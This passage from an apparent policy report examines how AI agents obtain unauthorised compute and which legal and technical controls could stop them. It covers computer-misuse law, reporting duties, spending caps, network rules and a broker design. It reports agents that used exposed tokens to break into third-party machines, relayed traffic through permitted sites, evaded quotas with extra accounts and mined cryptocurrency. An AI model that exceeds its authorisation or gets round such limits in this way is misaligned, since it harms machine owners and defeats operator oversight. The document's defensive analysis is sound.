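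### The British rules

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in some respects. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Using a program counts as access, so the offence can cover a hijacker who steals no information. The offence has no $5,000 threshold, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

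The intention does not have to concern a particular machine, so an operator could commit the offence by telling an agent to "use any machine you can find", knowing that this will include strangers' machines, even if the operator has never heard of the one the agent enters. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

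English courts have faced a question similar to the one in *Van Buren*. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), judges held that two police officers had not broken the Act by obtaining records from the police computer for private purposes. Two years later, the House of Lords criticised part of the judges' reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customer accounts but had looked at others. The Lords held that permission to see one set of data does not extend to similar data. On that reasoning, a researcher's permission to use one project's files would not cover a neighbouring project's files, even if the researcher's agent could open both.

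### Who has the guilty mind

Both countries' laws apply only if a person intended the access or knew that it was unauthorised. When criminals order an agent to break into machines, that person is easy to identify in principle. The operators of the agent that Symantec captured wrote their intentions into its instructions. American law also treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it directly, so acting through software is no defence.

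The OpenAI incident is harder because no one has produced evidence that anybody at the company wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face or the container at Modal. One agent wrote in its reasoning that its user had authorised only the target server. If a human employee had written that, it would be strong evidence of knowledge, and a court might attribute the knowledge to the employer. But the Ninth Circuit has described an agent as a tool, and a tool's written reasoning is not anyone's state of mind. The U.S. Code defines a "person" to include any "legal or other entity", which more naturally describes organisations than programs.

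Prosecutors could look at what the humans knew. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a person who believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. An operator who has seen an agent break into one server, turns off the logs and sets it running again would risk being treated as knowing about later break-ins. An operator who merely failed to read the logs has been careless, which is not enough for the main access offences. Even the American offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional unauthorised access.

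An operator can also learn of the unauthorised use while the agent is running. The Department of Justice accepts a clear written warning as evidence that the defendant knew, and an owner's email saying "your agent is on my machine" would count as one. An operator who leaves the agent running after that does so deliberately, which makes the law easier to apply than it was before the warning. However, the victim must first work out whom to email, which Hugging Face could not do for about a week.

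Researchers have some protection. Under federal policy, prosecutors should decline cases of good-faith security research, which means testing a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. This covers an experiment on the researchers' own servers, but it would be hard to apply to agents that left a test and entered the systems of a company that had no part in it.

Victims can sue without proving a crime. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, not an intention to break in, though courts often limit claims for purely financial loss. Trespass to chattels covers interference with someone's personal property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a computer's owner must show that the interference damaged the computer or impaired its operation. A hijacked machine running at full load for four days should meet that test more easily than one that relays a few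 web requests.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else was to blame. Under the federal CFAA, victims who suffer at least $5,000 of loss in a year can sue the violator, but the statute bars claims for negligent software design. A computer's owner who blames the agent's design would have to sue under state law.

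### Identity checks for cloud customers

An injured owner can sue only someone they can identify, which is one reason governments have considered making hosts check who their customers are, as banks have done for decades. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud hosts to find out whether each customer was foreign. Hosts would have had to collect and verify foreign customers' details, such as their name, address, source of payment and the network addresses used to reach the account. The proposal covered free trials and paid services, and also applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

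A second part would have required hosts to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one from 2021 about identity checks and one from 2023 about AI. The department took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order. The revocation removed the legal basis for the AI reports but not for the identity checks, which rested on the 2021 order.

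Identity checks would help most when an agent rents under a false name or when nobody is behind the account. They would give the host someone to contact and the victim someone to sue. They would also raise the cost of a new identity, *c* in the earlier arithmetic, making large groups of free accounts less profitable. They would not have stopped the DN42 agent, because its operator was a real person with a valid card.

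A successful identity check does not show that the customer approved what the agent did, and a thief who uses a stolen key is treated as the verified customer it belongs to. The 2024 proposal would also have required little from American customers beyond enough information to establish that they were American, so it would have made little difference to an agent with an American operator.

Privacy is a serious objection to identity checks. Journalists, political dissidents and people hiding from violent partners have good reasons to rent a server without handing over a passport. A host that stores thousands of identity documents also becomes a target for thieves, who could use them to pass other hosts' checks. A host can reduce this risk by using a service that confirms a customer's identity without passing on the documents, much as Stripe vouches for users to Cloudflare.

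The cost of checking customers matters most for small rentals. A $2 check would take two-fifths of the first month's revenue from a $5 server, but a trivial share of the revenue from a customer who spends $10,000 a month. A large host can spread the cost of building a checking system over millions of customers, while a small host may have to give up its free trials. Students and small companies use free trials to try out a service, though some people would welcome fewer of them.

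Customers can also move to hosts abroad. An agent can quickly compare hosts in dozens of countries and needs only one that does not check its customers. Software companies and bargain hunters can move too, so a country that acts alone in requiring checks may lose honest business, and the most determined evaders may be the first to leave. Checks could still be worthwhile if most of the useful processors were in a few countries that applied similar rules.

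Governments could limit the burden by setting a threshold, but the thresholds in AI policy are far too high for this purpose. The 2023 order used 10^26 calculations as its interim threshold for training a very large model. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second would need about 7,900 years to reach it, which would cost around $139 million at $2 an hour. A copy of a small open model needs only one suitable server at $1 to $2 an hour, and a customer renting fifty of them would look like an ordinary business. A threshold low enough to cover such rentals would also cover much of the host's normal business.

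### Duties to report incidents

Reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

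The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most unauthorised compute acquisition. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

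It is doubtful that the OpenAI incident met that definition. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents did get round controls, and a test of hacking ability differs from a test designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the state would also have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that doing so materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company could read the law in good faith and decide that it had nothing to report. An agent that quietly rented servers for a month would be even less likely to meet the definition.

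The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suits these cases better. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code, which companies sign voluntarily, adds deadlines. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack or the model copying its own weights out of the company, within five days of learning that the model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so its deadline would have been 25 July if the code applied.

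It is uncertain whether the AI Act applied, because it mainly covers models on the European market and most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. The argument that it applied is stronger for the few agents that ran on a public model. A rule that depends on a product's release is poorly suited to agents that can cause harm during testing.

Starting the reporting period when the developer becomes aware of a break-in also gives developers too little incentive to detect break-ins quickly. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, and the period would have started even later for a company with weaker monitoring. Starting it at the first break-in would be worse, because developers cannot report a break-in they do not know about. A duty to keep adequate logs would address the problem more directly.

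European hosts have separate duties under the NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law. A cloud host must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An incident is significant if it involves serious disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, so a single hijacked container might not qualify. The same test applies whether the intruder was a person or an agent.

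None of these rules would necessarily get a warning to the owner of a hijacked machine in time. Reports under SB 53 go to a state office, and reports under the European code go to regulators. Hugging Face needed to know in the first hours which company could switch the agents off, and OpenAI needed to know that the agents were its own. A shared emergency contact for AI developers and hosts would have helped both companies more that week than a report filed within 15 days.

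## Technical limits on what an agent can obtain and use

Contracts and laws are usually enforced after someone notices what an agent did. A technical limit can block a request for compute when the agent makes it, even if the operator isn't watching. The table lists six such limits in the order an agent is likely to encounter them.

| Limit | Renting | Spawning | Limit evasion | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
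| Narrow credential | Stops it on the operator's account | Stops new servers, misses processes on a machine the agent already controls | Stops requests for a larger quota, misses new accounts | Misses credentials the agent finds or steals |
| Quota | Caps the amount | Caps the amount | Misses extra accounts | Misses it, but limits what a thief can start on a victim's account |
| Spending cap | Caps the cost, sometimes late | Caps the cost of paid servers | Misses free accounts | Misses it, but limits a victim's bill |
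| Human approval | Stops what the person refuses | Stops what the person refuses | Stops sign-ups that need approval | Misses anything done outside the approval step |
| Outbound network rules | Stop purchases from unlisted hosts | Miss work inside the network | Stop sign-ups at unlisted hosts | Stop attacks on unlisted addresses |
| Expiry | Limits the duration | Limits the duration | Misses accounts the operator does not know about | Misses machines the operator does not control |

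### Narrow credentials

In the sales-records example, the agent held a credential for the company's cloud account. If that credential had only allowed the agent to read the records and save the results, the host would have refused the agent's request for a faster server. A narrow credential is the least burdensome of the six limits, because the operator sets it up once and it doesn't interrupt permitted work.

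An operator who lets an agent start servers also has to consider what those servers can do. On AWS, a server can have a role, a set of permissions available to programs running on it. An agent that isn't allowed to delete the company's database might get around that by starting a server whose role allows deletion. AWS therefore requires separate permission to give a server a particular role, and Google Cloud has a similar rule, as Zhu and Wang point out.

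Agents often work under their user's login and so have all the user's permissions. In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. An operator could use a separate identity to give an agent fewer permissions than its user has.

AWS also previewed Greenlight that week, a service that blocks an agent's tool calls if they would break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). A team writes its rules in ordinary language, and Greenlight translates them into formal logic. The rules are kept outside the agent's software, where the agent cannot change them, and Greenlight blocks any tool or network destination that the team has not approved. The analyst Frank Dickson says the service also looks for permissions that are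 dangerous only in combination (quoted in CBINEWS, 2026, *AWS推出Greenlight*).

Dickson notes that the proofs depend on the rules and on the tools' output. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", Greenlight cannot detect the error. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover other spellings. A language model drafts the rules, so they may be consistent but wrong. Greenlight's permission check covers only the gateway the customer names, so it does not confirm that the agent has no other route.

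Restricting the permissions on an agent's own credentials doesn't limit what it can do with credentials it finds elsewhere. OpenAI's agents, for example, used login tokens that strangers had left exposed online.

### Quotas

Hosts usually set quotas to cover all of a customer's work, so the quotas are often far higher than a single task needs. A quota of 240 virtual processors, the minimum that the DN42 agent's servers would have needed, would also allow 120 servers with two processors each. The quota doesn't limit how long the servers run, so an agent could use all 240 processors for an hour or a month without exceeding it.

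The operator can put the agent in a separate account with a small quota, which also keeps it from using up capacity that colleagues need. This limit works only if the agent doesn't have permission to request a larger quota or open more accounts.

### Why a billing alert is not a cap

Billing alerts notify the operator of spending but, unlike caps, do not stop it. AWS Budgets, AWS's main cost-tracking tool, sends alerts when spending reaches an amount the customer sets. AWS says it updates budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, but it promises only that the underlying billing data will be updated at least once a day. It warns that customers may incur further costs "before AWS Budgets can notify you".

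An agent spending at the DN42 agent's average rate of about $272 an hour would spend about $2,200 to $3,300 in 8 to 12 hours. An alert set at $50 and delayed that long could arrive after the agent had spent more than $2,000, and the operator would still have to read it.

AWS Budgets can also act at a threshold, for example by applying a policy that stops the account from creating more resources. This is closer to a cap, but it depends on the same delayed data, and blocking new servers leaves existing ones running.

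Large hosts have only recently introduced caps that cut off spending. Google Cloud launched its version in July 2026, and AWS followed on 16 September, according to Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*. The two work differently:

| | AWS spend limits | Google Cloud spend caps |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | A whole project, for up to 10 projects | One service in one project |
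| At the limit | AWS pauses the project and stops its resources | Google pauses new use of that service |
| Rented servers | Stopped | Keep running and charging |
| Overrun | Apparently not charged | Charged to the customer |
| Availability | A limited number of customers | Direct customers, for four services |

Google's cap would not have stopped spending like the DN42 agent's. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists the four eligible services, two for using AI models and two for running code on demand. It warns that the cap is not enforced instantly and that persistent resources, such as compute and storage, continue to incur charges.

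AWS describes its limit as the most a customer will pay for a project in a month. Its instructions for restarting a paused project mention usage that AWS did not charge for, which suggests that AWS covers any cost above the limit. The minimum limit is $20, or higher if AWS expects the project to cost more.

AWS customers can also choose gentler controls that act earlier. One blocks new servers about seven days before the project is expected to reach its limit, and another shuts down the project's most expensive resources about four days before. These controls suit spending that rises gradually, but they would act too late against an agent that spends the month's budget in an hour.

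Willison argues that hosts should apply hard caps by default and let customers opt out. The usual objection is that a business does not want its website to go down because it exceeded a budget. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but an hour offline could cost a large shop far more than that. AWS also deletes a paused project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. An operator can avoid most of these problems by putting the agent and the website in separate projects and capping only the agent's.

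As with Stripe's limits, a spending cap is little use if the agent can lift it. Only project owners can change an AWS spend limit, so the agent should not run as an owner. Google requires a specific permission to configure a cap. If someone manually lifts an enforced cap, it does not apply again that month unless they also raise the amount.

Newer tools limit spending on AI models and small purchases. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) describes a gateway to AWS's hosted models that lets administrators set dollar limits for users and groups. In May, AWS (2026) previewed a service that lets agents pay for data, tools and other agents, with a spending limit for each session. Twenty sessions with a $10 limit each could still cost $200, so the operator also needs to limit the number of sessions.

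### Human approval

A person who has to approve an action can consider things a cap doesn't cover, such as whether a purchase makes sense or which country a server is in. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that most organisations have people check each step an agent takes.

Checking every step takes a lot of time. Suppose the sales-records agent runs 400 commands in a night, and three of them would obtain more compute. An operator who spends 15 seconds on each command would need 100 minutes to check them all, but only 45 seconds to check those three.

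People who approve every action also miss things over time, according to Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS. NERSC warns about this approval fatigue too. If an operator is reading only one request in five by midnight and approving the rest unread, a purchase they would have refused has an 80% chance of going through. The record will then show that a person approved it, which is arguably worse than having no approval step.

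AWS sells Greenlight, which gives its chief executive, Matt Garman, a reason to want fewer interruptions. He argues that small error rates add up when an agent works alone. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one (Garman put it at about 35%). This is a good argument for checking agents, but not for having a tired person do the checking instead of software. It also depends on every mistake ruining the task. Most mistaken commands can be corrected, though an unapproved purchase may not be refundable.

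Large groups of agents make the problem worse. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many agents. If fifty agents each ask for approval once an hour, a request arrives every 72 seconds on average.

Approval also causes delay. If the agent asks for a faster server at midnight and the operator wakes at 7 a.m., the deadline passes before anyone answers. The operator could avoid this by approving a range of actions in advance, such as renting one extra server in the home country, for no more than $20, until 7 a.m. Software can enforce these limits, and the agent would need to wake the operator only to exceed them.

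For anything larger, the request should state the number of servers, the hourly price, who owns the machines and when they will shut down. An operator who sees only a technical command may approve something they would have refused if it had been described in plain language. The owner matters most, because the operator's approval cannot make it acceptable to use a stranger's machine.

### Outbound network rules

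An operator can list the addresses an agent may contact and block all others. Of the six limits, this is the strongest against hijacking, because an agent cannot break into a machine it cannot reach. It also stops the agent from signing up with unfamiliar hosts or paying for servers with cryptocurrency.

The rule has to block traffic, because an alert alone may come too late. For example, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged ROME's mining traffic, but some of the agent's traffic still reached the outside world.

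A permitted address can also serve many customers. AWS customers normally send their requests to the same public addresses, so a rule that allows AWS does not by itself stop an agent from using a stranger's account whose key it has found. An agent may also be able to reach a forbidden site by using a permitted one as a relay, as OpenAI's agents did with small applications on Hugging Face.

A short list of permitted sites makes the agent less useful. A coding agent may need to download software or read documentation from dozens of sites, but each site the operator adds is another possible route out. As a compromise, the operator can let the agent read from many sites but send data or log in to only a few. Network rules do not stop an agent from starting more workers inside the permitted network, such as fifty on the company's own cluster.

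### Expiry

An operator can set servers, credentials and subagents to stop working after a fixed time unless someone renews them. If the earlier limits fail, an agent's mistake then costs at most a few hours of rent, even if nobody notices it.

Anything an agent creates with a credential remains after the credential expires, so a server keeps running and incurring charges. The operator has to set a separate expiry for the server, and the agent must not be able to renew it. If a $2-an-hour server were forgotten from 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, a four-hour limit would reduce the bill from $126 to $8.

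AWS offers an open-source tool that can shut down resources when an account has used up its budget. According to AWS, the tool labels each supported resource "Inform", "Stop" or "Terminate". The default is "Inform", which only reminds the owner that the resource is in use, so an operator who wants an automatic shutdown has to change the label.

Expiry can also destroy useful work. Under a four-hour limit, the twenty-hour cleaning job would never finish unless the agent saved its progress. Expiry works only on resources the operator controls, so the operator's timer can't stop an agent that has copied itself to a hijacked machine.

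### Permission to buy and permission to use

Even when all six limits work as intended, an agent can obtain something its operator would not have allowed. In a September 2026 paper on runtime authorisation, Zhu and Wang argue that an agent with permission to buy a resource does not necessarily have permission to use what it receives.

Zhu and Wang prove that if the same payment record can lead to two different resources, and the operator's rules allow only one of them, no check on the record alone can be right about both. For example, two servers might each cost $20 and have identical orders and receipts, but one can only read the task's data while the other has administrator rights. The check must give the same answer for both, so it either approves the dangerous server or refuses the safe one.

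Their solution puts a broker, which is software that the agent cannot bypass, between the agent and the provider. The task in their main example allows the agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only server. The purchase goes through six steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent asks for the server, and the broker checks that the task allows it.
2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the $20 so that no other request can spend it.
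3. **Dispatch.** The broker sends the order with a fixed key, which stays the same if the broker has to send the order again.
4. **Quarantine.** The provider delivers the server, and the broker keeps the login details away from the agent.
5. **Resolve.** The broker asks the provider what the server can actually do, including its permissions and network access.
6. **Activate.** The broker compares the actual server, and everything else the agent holds, with the operator's current rules.

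Here the price, order and receipt are correct, but in the fifth step the broker detects that the server has administrator rights and access to outside networks, so it blocks activation. The agent has spent the money but cannot use the server. Quarantine does not necessarily stop the charges, so the operator still needs a spending cap and someone to cancel the order.

If a server passes, the agent receives a reference to the server instead of the password. For each later use, the broker issues a single-use permit and checks it again when the agent acts. A permit issued before a rule change therefore stops working after the change.

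### Free workers and refunds

In the second example, an agent enrols four free workers under different names when its task allows only one. The workers pass a budget check, but the broker traces the four names to one controller, activates the first worker and leaves the other three in quarantine.

In Zhu and Wang's notation, *H* is the set of resources already active, and a rule Φ(*H*) is true if the operator accepts that set. Before activating a new resource *x*, the broker tests Φ(*H* ∪ {*x*}). For the four workers, Φ is true when *H* contains at most one of them, so the first worker passes and the second fails because it would bring the count to two.

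A rule of this form can also cover combinations. An operator might let an agent read confidential records or publish on the internet, but not both. A list of permitted actions would include each of these, so an agent could hold both permissions. The broker checks the two together and refuses whichever the agent requests second. Zhu and Wang require that any set of resources that passes a rule still passes after the agent gives something up, so releasing a server can never put the agent in breach.

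In the refund example, an agent buys a service, receives a credential and then gets its money back, but the credential still works. The refund makes $20 available again, so a budget check permits another purchase. After five purchases and refunds, the agent would have spent nothing and hold five working credentials. The broker counts each credential as active until the provider confirms that nobody can use it, so with a limit of one active credential, it would refuse to activate the second.

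The fixed key in the dispatch step prevents a similar problem with retries. If an order times out and the broker sends it again, the key lets the provider recognise the repeat. This might have helped with the repeated deployments that probably inflated the DN42 bill, but only if the broker had treated them as retries of one order. If it had treated them as new orders, a limit on the number of active servers would have been needed to stop them.

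### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 constructed sequences of events, covering paid services, quotas, compute, credentials and subagents. Their software accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones: 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use the resource. A separately written checker gave the same result for every sequence and also rejected all 89 records the researchers had tampered with.

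They also tried six deliberately limited checks, including one based only on the price. Each accepted all 60 sequences, 40 of which were unsafe. The researchers had built the sequences to pass these checks, so the result illustrates their argument but does not measure how often real payment systems fail, as they acknowledge.

Another test connected parts of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to software that runs containers on a local machine. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. A complete sequence in the main software took a median of about two milliseconds, excluding network delays, permanent storage and the provider's own work, so the broker's decisions would add little delay compared with the minutes or hours a person might take.

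No language model chose the actions in these tests, and nobody rented a cloud server or paid a real provider. The results show that the software follows its rules in prepared cases, but not how it would perform against an agent trying to bypass it.

### What has to be true for the broker to work

The paper's proofs rest on eleven assumptions. The most important is complete mediation, which means every acquisition, delivered resource and later use passes through the broker. The Codex and Gemini versions exclude general shell commands and direct network access from this guarantee. These are the usual ways an agent might call a cloud service or break into a stranger's server, so an operator has to block them separately.

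Several other assumptions depend on the provider or on outside information. The broker must receive authentic information about what each resource can do and recognise when several names belong to one controller. If it cannot establish an important fact, it must assume the worst or refuse. After a timeout, the provider must let the broker check whether the order went through.

Zhu and Wang checked 32 published descriptions of payment, shopping, agent and tool protocols, and of replication tests, for 39 pieces of information that the broker would need. Nearly 99% of the possible entries (1,230 of 1,248) were missing from the descriptions. The broker would have to get some of them from the provider and work out others from its own records.

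Some existing services would also have to change. Cloudflare, for example, would have to send a new account's credential to the broker instead of the agent.

The design is therefore most promising for renting and for spawning through managed tools, because the operator controls the route and the provider can describe what it delivered. It can also limit evasion if it recognises the agent's aliases. It protects much less against hijacking, because an agent that breaks into a machine has no reason to use the broker. Outbound network rules help here by closing other routes, which makes complete mediation more realistic.

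### What a host can detect

A host does not know the operator's instructions, so it looks for unusual behaviour. Its evidence comes mainly from three places:

| Evidence | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic that scans many addresses or contacts mining services | Hijacking or mining | Permitted research |
| A sudden rise in spending | A stolen key or a runaway agent | A successful product launch |
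| Many sign-ups from one card, address or browser | Limit evasion | A university class or a company's new staff |

Google Cloud has added early warnings of unusual costs to its budgeting tools. It suggests that customers use daily variations to find services whose costs are rising quickly and then cap them. Such warnings should work better against LLMjacking than against cryptojacking. Google's investigators, quoted by Muncaster, say that LLMjacking can cause large spikes in charges within hours, while cryptojacking consumes resources gradually. A miner that uses slightly more compute each week may never trigger an alarm based on sudden changes.

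Even an accurate alarm will mostly flag innocent customers if misuse is rare. Suppose a host has a million accounts and 1,000 of them are misusing its service. An alarm that catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 950 guilty accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged accounts would deserve suspension. A host can reduce the share of false alarms by combining several signals, but it still needs people to examine the difficult cases.

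### Why a host sees an account

Hosts organise their records by account and credential, so one agent that opens twenty accounts looks like twenty customers. AWS's alerts about unusual spending break down the cause by account, region, service and type of usage, according to FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (2026). If twelve employees and three agents share an account, this breakdown may show which service caused the bill but not who used it.

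A host may not be able to tell from a request whether an agent sent it, because an agent, a script and a person using a command-line tool can all send the same request with the same credential. The model that chose the action may be running at a different company, which has the agent's reasoning but not the host's billing records.

AWS now estimates the cost of each agent that customers run on AgentCore, its service for agents (Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill*). This should help a company see which of its agents is overspending. But an agent running on a laptop with an ordinary AWS key is outside that service and would look like any other user of the key.

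### How suspension works

A host can revoke one credential, block one kind of action, pause a project or suspend the whole account. Revoking a credential causes the least disruption, but it leaves existing servers running, and the agent may already have created another one. Suspending the account is more reliable, but it also cuts off every other person and program that depends on the account.

Even an ordinary account suspension can do a lot of damage. According to the cloud computing newsletter Last Week in AWS, Google Cloud suspended Railway without a phone call first, although Railway spent at least $10 million a year there. Railway hosts applications for other developers, so suspending its account could also affect customers who have no contract with Google.

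When a host suspects an agent, waiting for the customer to answer may allow an attack on a third party to continue, but suspending the account immediately may shut down an innocent business. A reasonable compromise is to block new servers and suspicious outbound traffic at once, leave the rest running and contact the customer. If the agent is actively attacking someone, the host has a much stronger case for cutting off the whole account.

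A host's suspension also applies only to its own services. An agent with a copy or a credential elsewhere can continue, and the other hosts may not learn about the suspension. Muncaster reports that Google's investigators found thieves using credentials that included cloud keys, GitHub tokens and active login sessions. One theft can therefore give access to several services, each of which would have to act separately.

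### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label that links requests to a particular agent and, ideally, to its operator. With reliable identifiers, a host could stop one of a company's agents and leave the others working. The victim of an attack could also find out whom to contact, which took Hugging Face and OpenAI about a week in July 2026.

A host can fairly easily build its own identifier, such as the one AWS has in preview. An identifier that works across companies is harder to build because everyone has to agree on who issues it and what it means. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

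A misbehaving agent can leave the label off. Hosts could encourage honest operators to identify their agents by giving unlabelled traffic smaller quotas, but this would also penalise people who run ordinary scripts, since hosts often cannot tell a script from an unlabelled agent. Someone who steals an agent's credential may also get its identifier, and the host would then blame the wrong operator.

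It is also hard to say what counts as one agent. If an operator changes the model but keeps the instructions and memory, it is unclear whether the agent needs a new identifier. Fifty subagents could each have their own identifier or share their parent's. For compute, the practical choice is to record both the subagent's and the parent's identifiers, so that a host can stop one subagent or all of them.

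A permanent identifier would also threaten privacy, because companies could track everything an agent does for a person, from medical searches to job applications. An agent could instead have a different identifier at each host, and a trusted company could link these to the operator after a serious incident. This raises many of the same concerns as legal identity checks for cloud customers, although the trusted company would not have to reveal the operator's name to every host.

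### Population caps

A population cap limits how many agents or copies may be active at once. Zhu and Wang's design lets an operator limit how many descendants an agent may have and how many generations they may span. Such limits are useful for safety as well as for saving money, since Reid and colleagues list replicating groups of agents among the failures that concern safety researchers.

The cap has to apply to the whole group. If each agent may start five subagents and the operator allows three generations, the original agent can have 155 descendants (5 + 25 + 125) without any agent exceeding its own limit. A limit of twenty for the whole group would stop this in the second generation. Zhu and Wang's broker keeps a single count for everything under the same controller, issuer and version of the rules, so a new grant of permission doesn't give an agent a fresh allowance.

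However, the number of agents is a poor measure of compute. Fifty subagents that each read one log file may use less than a single agent training a model on 500 processors. An operator who wants to control cost or load should cap those directly. A cap on the number of agents makes more sense when the operator is worried about losing track of which agent is doing what, or about having too many machines to shut down in an emergency.

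A cap on subagents can also block useful work. If twenty subagents are stuck waiting for a reply, they may fill the cap and prevent the operator from starting one that could solve the problem. Making subagents expire after a set time would free their places automatically.

Within one company, the broker or the cluster's software can count active agents. A cap across the internet would require hosts to share a register of active agents, which would reveal a great deal about their customers' businesses. The register would also omit the agents that matter most here, because a copy on a hijacked machine would have no reason to register.
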